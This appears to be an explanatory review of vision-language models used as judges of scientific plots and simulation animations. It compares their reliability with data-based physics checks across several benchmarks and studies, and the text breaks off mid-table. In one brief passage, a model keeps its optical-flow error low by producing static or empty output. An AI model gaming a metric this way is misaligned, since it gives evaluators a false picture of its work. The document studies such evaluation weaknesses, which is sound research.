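# Vision-language models as judges of scientific plots and simulation animations: reliability, failures and calibration

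## What the judge sees and how it decides

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video frames as input as well as text. Because VLMs can answer questions about graphs and video, developers of systems that write scientific simulations have begun to use them as judges. Typically, a language model writes a program, the program draws a plot or an animation (the rendered output), and a VLM judge looks at it and decides whether the physics is right. For example, the judge might check whether a wave travels from left to right, whether colliding particles keep their total momentum, or whether heat spreads out. It usually works without the simulation data, meaning the positions, velocities and field values that the program computes at each step.

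### Programs that run and are still wrong

A faulty simulation can run without crashing and converge to a smooth answer to the wrong problem. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens in MOOSE, a widely used open-source platform where an input file sets out the equations, materials and boundary conditions. They gave three language models 220 requests and compared each resulting input, term by term, with one written by an expert. Among the inputs that ran, between 41% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 60% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) violated the expert's specification in at least one place. In a second round, where each model first wrote down the specification it meant to follow, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. On a subset that Song and colleagues solved and compared with the reference solution, 56 of the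 63 outputs that violated the specification were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check.

They also show five inputs, each with a single fault, for a substance diffusing in a rectangle with a round hole in it. One input makes the wall of the hole absorb the substance instead of blocking it, and another leaves out the source. A third uses a uniform diffusivity where it should vary from place to place, a fourth solves for a steady state when the request was for change over time, and the last has the wrong starting condition. All five converge to believable pictures. Anyone who saw only the faulty picture would have to know already what the right answer looks like to spot the fault.

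For a new problem, often nobody knows the correct output. Software testers call any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate an oracle, from formal specifications to known relations between outputs, and concludes that where all of them fall short, the last source of information is a human. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviews 62 studies and finds that scientific programs are a hard case. Some are written to find answers that nobody has yet. Others produce output too complex to predict by hand, and rounding errors make it hard to say how close to the expected value is close enough.

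Scientists check a program's output against a second program written independently, an exact solution or a laboratory measurement, or they rely on the professional judgement of someone who looks at it. Kanewala and Bieman list weaknesses for each method. A scientist who judges by eye can misinterpret a result or overlook a fault that changes the output only slightly, and may not be objective. In a literature search dating from January 2013, they also found no empirical study of how well these methods detect subtle faults. A VLM judge automates judging by eye. Its main attraction is that it needs no reference solution, but there is no obvious reason why it should avoid the weaknesses of a scientist's visual check.

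### From code to verdict

The benchmark *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives language models 168 simulation tasks drawn from 61 computer graphics papers. The model writes the solver, the part of the program that advances the physical state from one moment to the next, while the scene, camera and rendering stay fixed.

The first step is to run the code. If it does not finish within 600 seconds or produces no valid output, the task scores zero and the judge does not evaluate it. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid simulation for 82% of tasks and Kimi K2.7-Code for 38%.

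Next the benchmark renders the stored states as a video and picks out a few still frames for the judge, a step called frame sampling. Jiang and colleagues use 20 frames. One of their example data files, for a stack of ten rigid bodies, holds 301 states, 0.02 seconds apart, covering six seconds. Twenty frames spaced evenly over that time would be about a third of a second apart, so a quick bounce could begin and end between two of them. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges of AI-generated video, instead uses only models that accept video directly, so that each receives the whole clip.

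The judge receives the frames and a rubric, which lists the criteria and the scoring rules. A criterion is one physical statement to judge, such as "the wave travels left to right". WorldSolver has four criteria for each task: the key events happen in the right order, objects respond visibly when they interact, the characteristic phenomenon appears, and the motion is continuous. The model that writes the solver does not see these criteria. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, splits each physical law into a checklist of two or three sub-questions about something observable, which the judge answers.

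PhyGround queries the judge separately for each criterion, five to seven times per video, to keep unrelated criteria from interfering with one another. The form of the answer varies. WorldSolver's judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, PhyGround's judge scores each from 1 to 5, and *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) asks for PASS, FAIL or UNCERTAIN based on eight frames.

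Last, some rule has to turn several verdicts into one. Jiang and colleagues take the plain average,

$$V = \tfrac{1}{4}(V_1 + V_2 + V_3 + V_4).$$

The rule for combining criterion scores matters a good deal. Under an average, an animation that earns full marks on three criteria and zero on the characteristic phenomenon still scores 0.75. A stricter rule, under which every criterion must pass, can reject correct animations. If there are five criteria and the judge wrongly fails each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, independently, a perfectly correct animation passes with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so the system rejects nearly a quarter of correct animations. Cao and colleagues avoid picking weights by hand, but their method requires scores from human viewers. Their judge rates the severity of each type of error from 0 to 5, and they fit a linear formula that maps those ratings onto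 the human scores.

In WorldSolver, half of a task's score comes from data checks, which are tests computed from the simulation data without images. Jiang and colleagues say they use these checks because a judge that depends on separate frames may miss errors in the motion between them.

### References, pairs and stills

The practice began with plots. *MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou et al., February 2024) used GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI, to review draft plots and send suggestions to the model that wrote the plotting code. This feedback raised the average score for GPT-4's plots from 53.44 to 61.16 out of 100, as scored by GPT-4V itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024), released the same month, was one of the first broad tests of such judges and compared eleven models with human raters.

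MatPlotAgent used GPT-4V in two roles, and the difference between them recurs throughout later work. As a reviewer, the model saw the user's request and the draft figure but not the correct figure. As a scorer, it saw the draft next to the correct figure and was told to give more points for closer resemblance. Resemblance is easier to judge than correctness because the reference image already shows what is right. But a correct plot doesn't always resemble the reference. Yang and colleagues had to add an exception for plots of randomly generated data, and a turbulent flow started from slightly different conditions would need the same exception. A new simulation has no reference image, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of the physics.

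A judge can also compare two outputs instead of scoring one. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on answers to questions about images. GPT-4V's scores on a five-point scale correlated with human scores at only 0.490, but it agreed with people on 77.3% of pairs when ties were excluded and 63.6% when they were included. The correlation and the percentages are not directly comparable, since random guessing would get 50% of the pairs without ties. Part of the problem with single scores was that some models used little of the scale. Gemini, for example, gave most answers about 4 out of 5. Comparing pairs avoids this problem, but a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. *Judge Anything* (2025) therefore runs comparisons with the order switched, repeats every judgement three times and takes the majority. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats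 scoring, comparing pairs and ranking a whole batch as the three standard settings.

Pairwise comparison is useful for choosing among drafts, but not for deciding whether a simulation's physics is right, because one of the two simulations wins even if both are wrong. A program that has to accept or reject a simulation needs a verdict on that simulation alone.

The judge sees the whole of a plot, and the difficulty is in reading details such as axes, scales and small differences between curves. With an animation, it usually sees only a selection of frames and has to infer the motion from them. A single frame of a travelling pulse does not show which way the pulse is moving, but a plot of its position against time can show the direction as the slope of a line.

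### Counting the errors

A judge can pass an output that is physically wrong (a false acceptance) or fail one that is physically right (a false rejection). *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors a "miss" and a "false alarm", and treats every oracle as an aid that sometimes points to the wrong decision. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it makes no false acceptances and *complete* if it makes no false rejections; in general, no oracle is both.

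Suppose an expert and a VLM judge both examine 100 animations. The counts here are invented.

| | Expert: physics right | Expert: physics wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 76 | 12 (false acceptances) | 88 |
| Judge fails | 4 (false rejections) | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of cases where the two agree, here (76 + 8)/100, or 84%. The judge is much less reliable on wrong animations than on right ones. It rejects 4 of the 80 right animations (5%) and accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). A judge that accepted every animation without looking would reach 80% accuracy on the same set.

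Cohen's kappa allows for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce. The judge passes 88% of animations and the expert 80%, so if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other they would both say "right" in 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704 of cases and both say "wrong" in 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.728. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

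$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.728}{1 - 0.728} \approx 0.41$$

A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. If the same judge, with the same 5% and 60% error rates, sees 100 right and 100 wrong animations, a mix closer to what Song and colleagues found in runnable code, it passes 95 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Accuracy drops to 67.5% and kappa to 0.35, and 60 of the 155 animations it passes, or 39%, are wrong, compared with 12 of 88, or 14%, in the first set. Its pass rate is 77.5% when the true rate is 50%, though one can correct for this gap if both error rates are known. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the proportion of wrong outputs in the test set, and the false acceptance rate is the first number to look for when the judge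 is used to screen out bad physics.

Many judges give graded scores, which need other measures. Correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores, while Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen good output higher than a randomly chosen bad one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Neither correlation nor AUC depends on the pass mark. If a judge added 20 points to every score, both would stay the same, but the judge would pass more wrong simulations.

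MatPlotAgent offers this kind of evidence for its scorer. Yang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.876 for plots by GPT-4 and 0.836 for plots by GPT-3.5. They drew 100 random subsets of 25 plots each, averaged both sets of scores within every subset and correlated the averages. The averaging should not inflate the correlation, because both averages cover the same randomly drawn plots and their expected correlation is about the same as that between scores for individual plots. Blank figures are more likely to inflate it. The scoring prompt tells the model to give a zero whenever the code drew nothing, and a human would presumably do the same, so every such case adds to the correlation without testing whether the model can read a plot.

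All of these statistics treat the human verdict as correct, but human raters also disagree with one another. Judge–human agreement is therefore usually compared with human–human agreement, which is how closely people match each other on the same items. If two experts reach a kappa of only 0.45 on a set of animations, a judge at 0.41 is doing nearly as well as a second expert would, but it falls far short if the experts reach 0.9.

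## The case for judging from rendered frames

Shende and Camburn, whose judge answers PASS, FAIL or UNCERTAIN, turned to rendered frames after an earlier version of their system broke down on complex simulations. That version tried to capture values from the simulation code while it ran, and it failed mostly because of how the programs were written rather than the physics. Some electromagnetic simulations stored their fields in arrays of unexpected shapes. Other programs computed the whole history before drawing any of it. In others, the system could not reliably insert hooks, the extra lines of code that record internal values.

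All of these programs drew an animation, though, which is the main practical reason to judge from frames. A language model that writes a simulation from scratch chooses its own variable names, units and array layouts. A data check that adds up the momentum must first identify which array holds the velocities and which holds the masses. A judge of frames can skip this step, because a video of a gas and a video of a radio wave arrive in the same format. This argument is weaker for a system that writes its own code, since the system could require every program to save its state in an agreed layout, as Jiang and colleagues do in WorldSolver.

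### What a look can catch

Research problems often have many acceptable answers. In *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, Ali-Dib and Menou (2023) tested GPT-4 on 47 computational physics problems at PhD level and above. They decided against unit tests, the short automatic checks that programmers normally use, because a continuum of outputs would have been acceptable. A judge that works from criteria needs only some that every acceptable answer meets, and a language model can write new criteria for each request.

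Many faults are also plain to the eye. One of Ali-Dib and Menou's problems asked for an acoustic wave, and GPT-4 set up a diffusion equation instead. In one dimension the two equations are

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2} = c^2\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

The wave equation and the diffusion equation look alike on the page, but a pulse that starts from rest splits into two pulses that travel apart under the wave equation, while under the diffusion equation it stays where it is and flattens. A viewer can see which of these happened without knowing the exact solution. Shende and Camburn show two more faults of this kind: a flow that stays static when it should shed vortices, and an electromagnetic wave that has broken up into a checkerboard pattern, a classic sign of numerical instability.

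Judging from rendered frames may even catch faults that nobody thought to check for. Data checks cover only quantities chosen in advance, and Jiang and colleagues concede that no finite set of metrics covers every physical rule. A person watching an animation will notice a ball sinking through the floor even if no check covers it. A VLM might detect it too, but cannot report it if it returns verdicts only on listed criteria.

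The time and money needed for grading also matter. Ali-Dib and Menou estimate that they spent about 10 hours grading, or nearly 13 minutes per solution, on top of 20 hours designing the problems and the evaluation. Shende and Camburn put the cost of having a VLM check the frames at about $0.02 per animation, low enough to check every draft.

### Four agents and a loop

Shende and Camburn's system turns a request in ordinary language into a two-dimensional animation, using a separate agent (a language model with its own instructions) for each stage. The first agent rewrites the request as a description of a physical situation. The second turns that description into technical requirements, including suitably scaled parameters. The third writes the program, runs it, and fixes syntax errors, crashes, timeouts and programs that finish without drawing anything, before the validator takes over for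 the last stage.

Shende and Camburn's evaluation runs the animation in an isolated process and saves eight frames at equal time intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the frames and the criteria for that problem, and returns a verdict and a confidence score for each criterion. The final score, which they call physics accuracy, is a percentage that weights the criteria by priority.

When the percentage falls below the target, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the feedback and sends it to the agent that writes the requirements if the parameters look wrong, or to the agent that writes the code if the program looks wrong. The loop ends when the score reaches the target, when three rounds bring no improvement, or after ten rounds. If no attempt reaches the target, the user gets the highest-scoring one. Most scenarios needed only one or two rounds.

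The whole process costs about $0.20 per animation. Preparing the context and criteria is the largest expense at $0.08, while writing the code costs $0.06 and looking at the frames costs $0.02.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 does nearly all of this work. It interprets the request, writes the program, prepares the criteria and judges the frames. If it gets the physics of a request wrong, the same error can enter both the program and the criteria, and the animation will then pass.

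### Who awarded the 91%

Shende and Camburn list ten test scenarios. Eight are physical, including a gas of colliding hard spheres, shallow-water waves and a soliton (a solitary wave that keeps its shape as it travels). The other two are an animation of population growth in Southeast Asia and a deliberately ill-posed request. Their headline figures, which they call preliminary, cover seven scenarios. Average physics accuracy was 91%, and 86% of the scenarios, or six of the seven, reached the 85% target. They do not name the seven, but these counts match their descriptions of seven physical scenarios, six of which reached the target and one of which missed it. They give no separate result for the eighth, bubble formation in a liquid.

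The validator that decided when the loop could stop also supplied these scores, and no independent expert rated the animations. The 91% is therefore the validator's own assessment. It measures the accuracy of the physics only if the validator is reliable, which the experiment did not test.

Retrying makes the figure harder to interpret. Suppose the code is wrong every time and the judge accepts a wrong animation 20% of the time, independently of its other verdicts. The chance that it accepts at least one of three attempts is

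$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49.$$

Keeping the best of several scores can only raise the average, though most scenarios finished too quickly for this to have a large effect.

For comparison, Shende and Camburn cite a success rate of about 40% from Ali-Dib and Menou's study for code that a model writes in one attempt, but the two results have very little in common.

| | Self-checking pipeline | 40% baseline |
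|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with revisions | GPT-4 in October 2023, one attempt |
| Problems | 7 animation scenarios | 47 problems in celestial mechanics, stellar physics, fluid dynamics and chaos |
| Evidence | 8 rendered frames | The code, which the graders did not systematically run |
| Grader | The pipeline's own validator | The two researchers |
| Pass mark | A score of at least 85% | Enough sound physics and code to scrape through a take-home exam |

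It is unclear whether the 40% baseline is too low. Ali-Dib and Menou considered none of GPT-4's solutions fully satisfactory, so counting only fully satisfactory solutions would have lowered it to zero. The small number of scenarios also leaves the success rate uncertain, since six successes out of seven give an exact 95% confidence interval of 42% to 99.6%.

A fairer comparison would give the same model the same requests with and without the visual check, and have experts rate the results without knowing which was which. Shende and Camburn ran a looser comparison on four scenarios. The single-attempt versions failed in three of them: the static flow, the checkerboard, and a heat-diffusion animation that showed a steady state when the request was for change over time. The pipeline's versions looked right in all four. But the researchers judged the results themselves, and neither the vortex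 flow nor the heat diffusion is on their list of ten. The pipeline also has agents for requirements and code repair that a single attempt lacks, so some of the improvement may not come from checking frames. Shende and Camburn say that larger controlled studies are necessary.

### Two false rejections

The most informative part of the study is its account of two failures. One involved the Gray–Scott model, a pair of equations for two chemicals in a layer that is constantly fed and drained. One chemical turns the other into more of itself, and the result is a pattern of spots or stripes. If $u$ and $v$ are the two concentrations, $F$ the feed rate and $k$ the rate of an extra loss of the second chemical, then

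$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u\nabla^2 u - uv^2 + F(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v\nabla^2 v + uv^2 - (F+k)v.$$

The validator marked the animation down because it expected energy to stay constant. The Gray–Scott equations contain no energy variable, and even the total amount of chemical changes. Adding the two equations and integrating over a region with closed edges removes the reaction and diffusion terms, and leaves

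$$\frac{d}{dt}\int (u+v)\,dA = \int \big[F(1-u) - (F+k)v\big]\,dA,$$

which is generally not zero. Shende and Camburn considered the animation physically correct. They acknowledge that their validator assumes conservative systems, which suggests that friction, viscosity or an open boundary could cause the same mistake. They propose other measures for such cases, such as entropy production or the formation of patterns. The answer format may not have helped either, because PASS, FAIL and UNCERTAIN leave no way to report that a criterion does not apply.

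The other failure involved double-diffusive convection, in which differences in both temperature and salinity drive a fluid's motion. Heat spreads through water about a hundred times faster than salt, and the resulting patterns can develop slowly. The VLM first labeled the gradual change "static", and the scenario passed only after several rounds.

These are different kinds of error, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what an observer with perfect eyesight and all the simulation data would have answered. For Gray–Scott, that observer would also have failed the animation, because the criterion was wrong. A data check for energy conservation would have made the same mistake. The fix is to correct the list of criteria, which a specialist could do before any frames are rendered. For double-diffusive convection, the observer would have seen the fluid moving. The criterion was reasonable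 but the VLM misread the frames, so the fix has to change the frames, perhaps by spacing them further apart or stretching the colour scale.

The feedback loop treats both errors as faults in the simulation. If the first convection animation was already correct, the loop kept revising correct work until the judge detected movement. Shende and Camburn do not describe what changed between the rejected version and the accepted one. A faster or exaggerated flow might have passed the judge but been less physically accurate.

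Both cases are false rejections, but they don't show that the judge tends to be too strict. People look into rejections to find out why the scenario failed. An acceptance ends the loop, so false acceptances would have gone unnoticed without an expert to review the accepted animations.

### Plots with a known answer

Static plots provide better evidence that looking at the rendered image helps. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes adding a VLM judge to cmbagent, a system that analyzes data in cosmology and other fields without human help. Whenever the system draws a new plot, GPT-4o writes a rubric from the task description. The judge then applies the rubric to the image without seeing the code.

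In their main example, the task was to plot the power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The curve shows how strongly the radiation's temperature varies at different angular scales, labeled by a number $\ell$ that is larger for smaller scales. The rubric required a first peak near $\ell = 220$ with a height of about 5,600 μK². The judge rejected the plot after finding values that were orders of magnitude too high and a first peak near $\ell = 900$. A debugging agent with access to the code then found that the program had multiplied the spectrum by $\ell(\ell+1)/2\pi$ twice. The plot passed after the agent's finding led to a repair.

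The judge reached the right verdict but probably misidentified the peak. The extra factor grows roughly as $\ell^2$, so it lifts the later peaks far above the first. The tall peak near 900 was most likely the third, which normally sits a little above 800. A judge can evidently reach the right verdict on a grossly wrong plot while misreading it, but a similar misreading might lead to a wrong verdict when the plot's error is less obvious.

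A model given no reference solution may still have something close to one in memory. In this example, GPT-4o could give the peak's position and height without a reference image because the curve is one of the best known in cosmology. For a simulation that nobody has run before, it could write down general expectations but not the numbers.

Gandhi and colleagues also ran a test that the judge did not grade. They generated ten datasets from known models, gave the system a plausible but wrong hypothesis for each, and counted how often it found the right model. Without feedback, the coding agents solved two or three of the ten. The full workflow solved five when the judge, either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only text. When the judge also received the plots, the workflow solved seven with GPT-4o and eight with Gemini. With either judge, the workflow still solved every task it had solved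 from text alone. Both versions that received the plots also solved a task that no other version did, an oscillator whose frequency drifts over time.

This comparison is much cleaner than the one between 86% and 40% because the workflow stays the same and the answers are known, but the difference is only two or three tasks out of ten. The judge had fit statistics as well as images, so the result supports adding images to numbers more than relying on images alone. The coding agents in the correction workflow also had instructions to draw aids that an ordinary animation lacks, such as a theoretical curve over the data or a panel of residuals (the differences between data and fit).

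### Simulated motion and six students

*SimuScene*, the dataset in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026), also relies on VLM-based verification. In *VisPhyWorld*, Liang, Ku and colleagues (2026) make judging easier by giving the judge the original video as a reference. They show a model two frames from a short clip, such as a ball hitting a stack of blocks, and ask for a program that recreates the event. A physics engine computes the motion. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the resulting video with the original and scores it from 1 to 10. Its instructions reserve a 1 for videos that violate physical laws, however realistic they look.

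Across 209 scenes, the best system, Gemini 3 Pro writing for the Three.js graphics library, averaged only 3.80. The judge did catch failures that a simpler measure missed. Liang and colleagues compared each video with the original by optical flow, the movement of pixels from frame to frame. Qwen3-VL-Plus with the p5.js library had the lowest flow error, 20.82, but it reconstructed the scenes poorly, and the judge gave it 1.46 out of 10. In one case study, a model kept its flow error low by producing static or empty output. Optical flow is itself computed from pixels, so these results show only that the judge improved on another image measure, not on a check of the data.

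To calibrate the judge, Liang and colleagues asked six graduate students in science and engineering to compare the videos with the originals. The students scored each video from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had made it. Liang and colleagues report "the same broad trend" as in the automatic metrics: the better code-writing models and the video generator Veo 3.1 ranked at the top, and the weak generators at the bottom. They do not give a correlation between the students' scores and the judge's. The averages for three video generators show why that correlation would be useful. The last two columns show where each average falls between the lowest and highest possible scores.

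| Video generator | Judge (1–10) | Students (1–5) | Judge, position on scale | Students, position on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 2.62 | 4.50 | 18% | 88% |
| Sora 2 | 2.35 | 2.83 | 15% | 46% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 1.25 | 1.16 | 3% | 4% |

The order is the same, but the students put Veo near the top of their scale and the judge put it near the bottom. With a pass mark in the middle of the scale, Veo's typical video would pass on the students' scores and fail on the judge's. Liang and colleagues describe the judge's scores as intentionally conservative and report that Veo often produces implausible motion and contacts. The judge may have penalized physical errors that the students did not, or it may simply have been too harsh. Finding out which would require comparing the two scores for each clip, not just the averages.

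Agreement is also easier to reach on the ranking of systems than on single animations. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for code that simulates three-dimensional scenes, had ten people with simulation experience rate the output of three systems on 40 prompts. An automatic score based on the images correlated with their ratings of physical accuracy at 0.82, but the paper warns that differences between the systems account for much of this. If one system is nearly always bad and another nearly always good, a score that only tells the two apart will correlate well with expert ratings, even if it cannot detect the good system's occasional failures. The paper recommends using the image scores to rank systems, not to replace measurements of the simulation's state.

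In one experiment, Liang and colleagues extracted the physical parameters from the generated programs and compared them with the true values. All three models they tested got gravity right, but their starting speeds were off by 1.69 to 2.39 on average, against a true average of 2.59. Gemini 3 Pro, whose videos the judge scored highest, had the largest error in the masses of moving objects, 0.59 against a true average of 1.25. Some parameter errors cannot show up in any frame. If a program multiplies every mass in a rigid-body collision by the same factor and keeps the starting velocities, the animation stays the same.

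## The case for checking the simulation data

A simulation program stores the exact masses, positions, velocities and forces in a collision, so supporters of data checks see little sense in estimating them from a picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoAgentic*, describe a system that writes programs for the Chrono physics engine and say that a VLM judge of video "scores appearance, not dynamics". *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for 3D worlds that run in a web browser, lists exact coordinates, velocities, collision states and conserved quantities among the things a judge cannot reliably recover from screenshots.

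Contact is the simplest example of something an image can leave unclear. Two balls whose outlines overlap may be touching, may have sunk into each other, or one may be a metre behind the other. Forces are visible only through the motion they cause. A block at rest on a table looks the same whether the program balances its weight with an upward push or simply holds it in place. Total momentum and energy depend on the mass and speed of every object, including any that are hidden or outside the frame.

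Video frames also limit how precisely a judge can measure motion. Suppose a ball crosses a scene four metres wide at one metre per second, and the judge gets 20 frames from a six-second video, each 768 pixels wide. The ball moves about 61 pixels between frames. If the judge misplaces the ball by three pixels in one frame, it gets the speed wrong by 5%, which is the maximum momentum drift that *PhysCodeBench* tolerates.

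### From a law to a number

A data check starts from an equation that should hold at every moment and computes the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. It divides the residual by a typical size, so that the result has no units, and then reduces the values from all the time steps to a single number, often the largest. For mass, this gives

$$e_{\text{mass}} = \max_t \frac{\left|\,M(t) - M(0) - \int_0^t Q\,dt'\right|}{M(0)},$$

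where $M$ is the total mass and $Q$ is the net rate at which mass enters the region. In a closed box $Q$ is zero and the total must stay constant. In an open system like the Gray–Scott model, the total may change, but only by as much as the inflow, outflow and reactions allow.

The check for momentum has the same form:

$$e_{\text{mom}} = \max_t \frac{\left\|\,p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t F_{\text{ext}}\,dt'\right\|}{s_p}, \qquad p = \sum_i m_i v_i .$$

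Here $F_{\text{ext}}$ is the total force from outside the system, its integral over time is the impulse, and $s_p$ is a typical momentum for the scene. *PhysCodeBench* uses a simpler version for collisions, $\|\Delta p\|/\|p(0)\|$, which must stay within 5% while the bodies interact. This version assumes that no external force acts on the bodies. It also fails when two equal balls meet head-on at the same speed, because it divides by their total initial momentum, which is zero.

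*Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) tried to use changes in total momentum to detect errors in a neural network's predictions for a rigid-body scene with walls. The check left out the impulse from the walls, and its average AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Every bounce off a wall correctly reverses part of the momentum, so the residual was effectively a count of bounces. A similar check on energy reached an AUC of 0.80.

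For penetration, the check uses the signed distance $d_{ij}$ between the surfaces of two bodies, which is positive when there is a gap and negative when they overlap:

$$e_{\text{pen}} = \max_t \frac{\max\left(0,\, -\min_{i,j} d_{ij}(t)\right)}{L}.$$

If the length scale $L$ is 0.2 metres and the deepest overlap is one centimetre, the error is 0.05. Somebody still has to choose the scale and the largest acceptable error.

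Many other laws can be checked the same way. *SCENARIO* (2026), a project that simulates scenes for training video generators, requires that a flying object follow its ballistic path, that mechanical energy never grow on its own, and that friction stay within the Coulomb limit (at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together). A residual compares the simulation with a law, so none of these checks needs the correct answer in advance. Shende and Camburn object that existing numerical verification methods depend on pre-computed reference solutions, but their objection applies to methods that compare a simulation with a known solution, not to residuals.

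*PhysCodeBench* applied such checks to 102 test cases with rigid bodies and simple mechanics. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs ran successfully, they passed an average of 35.3% across four types of check, including 37.5% for momentum. Two VLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, gave the same model's videos average plausibility ratings of 3.6 and 3.5 out of 5. The judges rated a different sample of the test videos, so the ratings and check results can't be compared case by case. Even so, the average ratings give little indication that the programs failed about two thirds of the checks.

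### Twenty frames against the full record

In WorldSolver, Jiang and colleagues apply both kinds of test to the same simulations. The tasks cover seven areas, including fluids, rigid bodies, cloth, and hair-like rods and strands. The model has to write the solver using basic scientific libraries, without an existing physics engine, and export raw quantities such as positions, velocities and contact forces. The tasks specify which quantities to export, but not which laws the benchmark will check.

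GPT-5.6 Sol judges the 20 frames five times, and the benchmark averages the results to get the visual half of the score. The physical half is the average of three to five checks on the stored states, each of which converts an error into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote some of the solvers it judged, and it had the best overall result, 48.7 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 followed with 46.7, and the other five models scored between 17.1 and 29.3.

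To validate the judge, expert annotators scored 231 of the 661 simulations that had produced a video. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.730 (Pearson) and 0.713 (Spearman). On 40 simulations that more than one annotator rated, the experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.624 and 0.607. The judge did very well by the usual standard of human–human agreement, though that standard is imprecise here because it rests on only 40 simulations. A rough 95% confidence interval for the human Pearson correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.78, which includes the judge's 0.730.

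The more serious limitation is that the expert annotators saw the same frames as the judge and used the same criteria. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol reads a set of frames much as an expert would. It can't reveal errors that aren't visible in the frames, because the annotators couldn't see them either.

The two halves of the score differed by almost 26 points in one run, for which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a solver for a chain of billiard balls that pass on an impulse. The judge gave the video 99.5 out of 100, while the data checks gave the run 73.7. Jiang and colleagues publish the errors and the total, but the scores in the last column are inferred. They reproduce the total exactly if each score falls linearly from 1 to 0, reaching 0 at an error of 1 for momentum and 2 for position.

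| Data check on the billiard run | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Balls do not overlap each other or the table | 0 | 1 |
| Change in total momentum matches the external forces | 1.0 | 0 |
| Positions match the velocities | 0.101 | 0.949 |
| Contact forces between the balls cancel | 0 | 1 |

The gap comes from momentum, apart from a position mismatch of at most 1.5 centimetres. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the video is convincing but the data show a hard-to-see inconsistency.

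The inconsistency may lie in the exported forces rather than in the motion. The check compares the change in momentum with the external forces that the solver exported. If the solver correctly slows the balls through friction with the table but omits friction from its list of external forces, the momentum changes with no recorded force to explain it. The error would then be exactly 1 if the check divides by the larger of the two sides, although 1 may also be the highest value the check can return. In that case the balls would move correctly, and the judge's 99.5 would describe the animation better than the 73.7. Settling this would require recomputing the forces independently of the solver's list.

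The same doubt applies to another of their examples, a spinning cylinder in which particles gather into bands. GPT-5.6 Sol's solver produced convincing bands, but the exported forces of the particles on the fluid and of the fluid on the particles did not cancel. That could be an error in the physics or in the export. A falling cloth gives a stronger reason to check the data. The solvers by Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5 received similar visual scores, but in Qwen's version the cloth had passed into the obstacle and many of its elements had turned inside out, which is a fault in the simulated shape itself.

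Exported data can also hide a fault. WorldSolver's penetration check on the billiard run uses contact distances supplied by the solver. If the solver measured them wrongly, the check could pass while two balls overlapped. Recomputing the distances from the stored positions and known shapes would remove that risk. Checking positions against velocities can also expose inconsistencies in the export.

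Across all the rigid-body tasks, every model scored higher with the judge than with the data checks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 65.5 from the judge and 44.2 from the data checks. For plastic and complex materials, the data checks gave the higher scores. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in such materials even a small violation can ruin the appearance. Alternatively, the checks chosen for those materials may be easier to pass. The averages alone do not show which explanation is right, because the judge's scores are not directly comparable with those from the data checks.

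### Forty planted errors

A cleaner test is to put known errors into working programs and count how many each method finds. In *VideoRSI*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for programs that describe three-dimensional scenes, which a video generator later turns into realistic footage. They made 40 faulty programs, ten for each of four errors: objects passing into each other, objects jumping from one place to another, objects hovering without support, and a camera running into something. They also kept the 40 originals.

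The VLM judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. It received 6, 12 or 24 frames in order, with their times, and was asked directly whether an error was present. Its verdict was the majority of its repeated answers. The data checks instead ran each program and recorded the camera's position and a three-dimensional box around every object.

| Method | Geometric errors found (of 30) | Camera collisions found (of 10) |
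|---|---|---|
| Judge, 6 frames | 4 (13.3%) | 6 (60%) |
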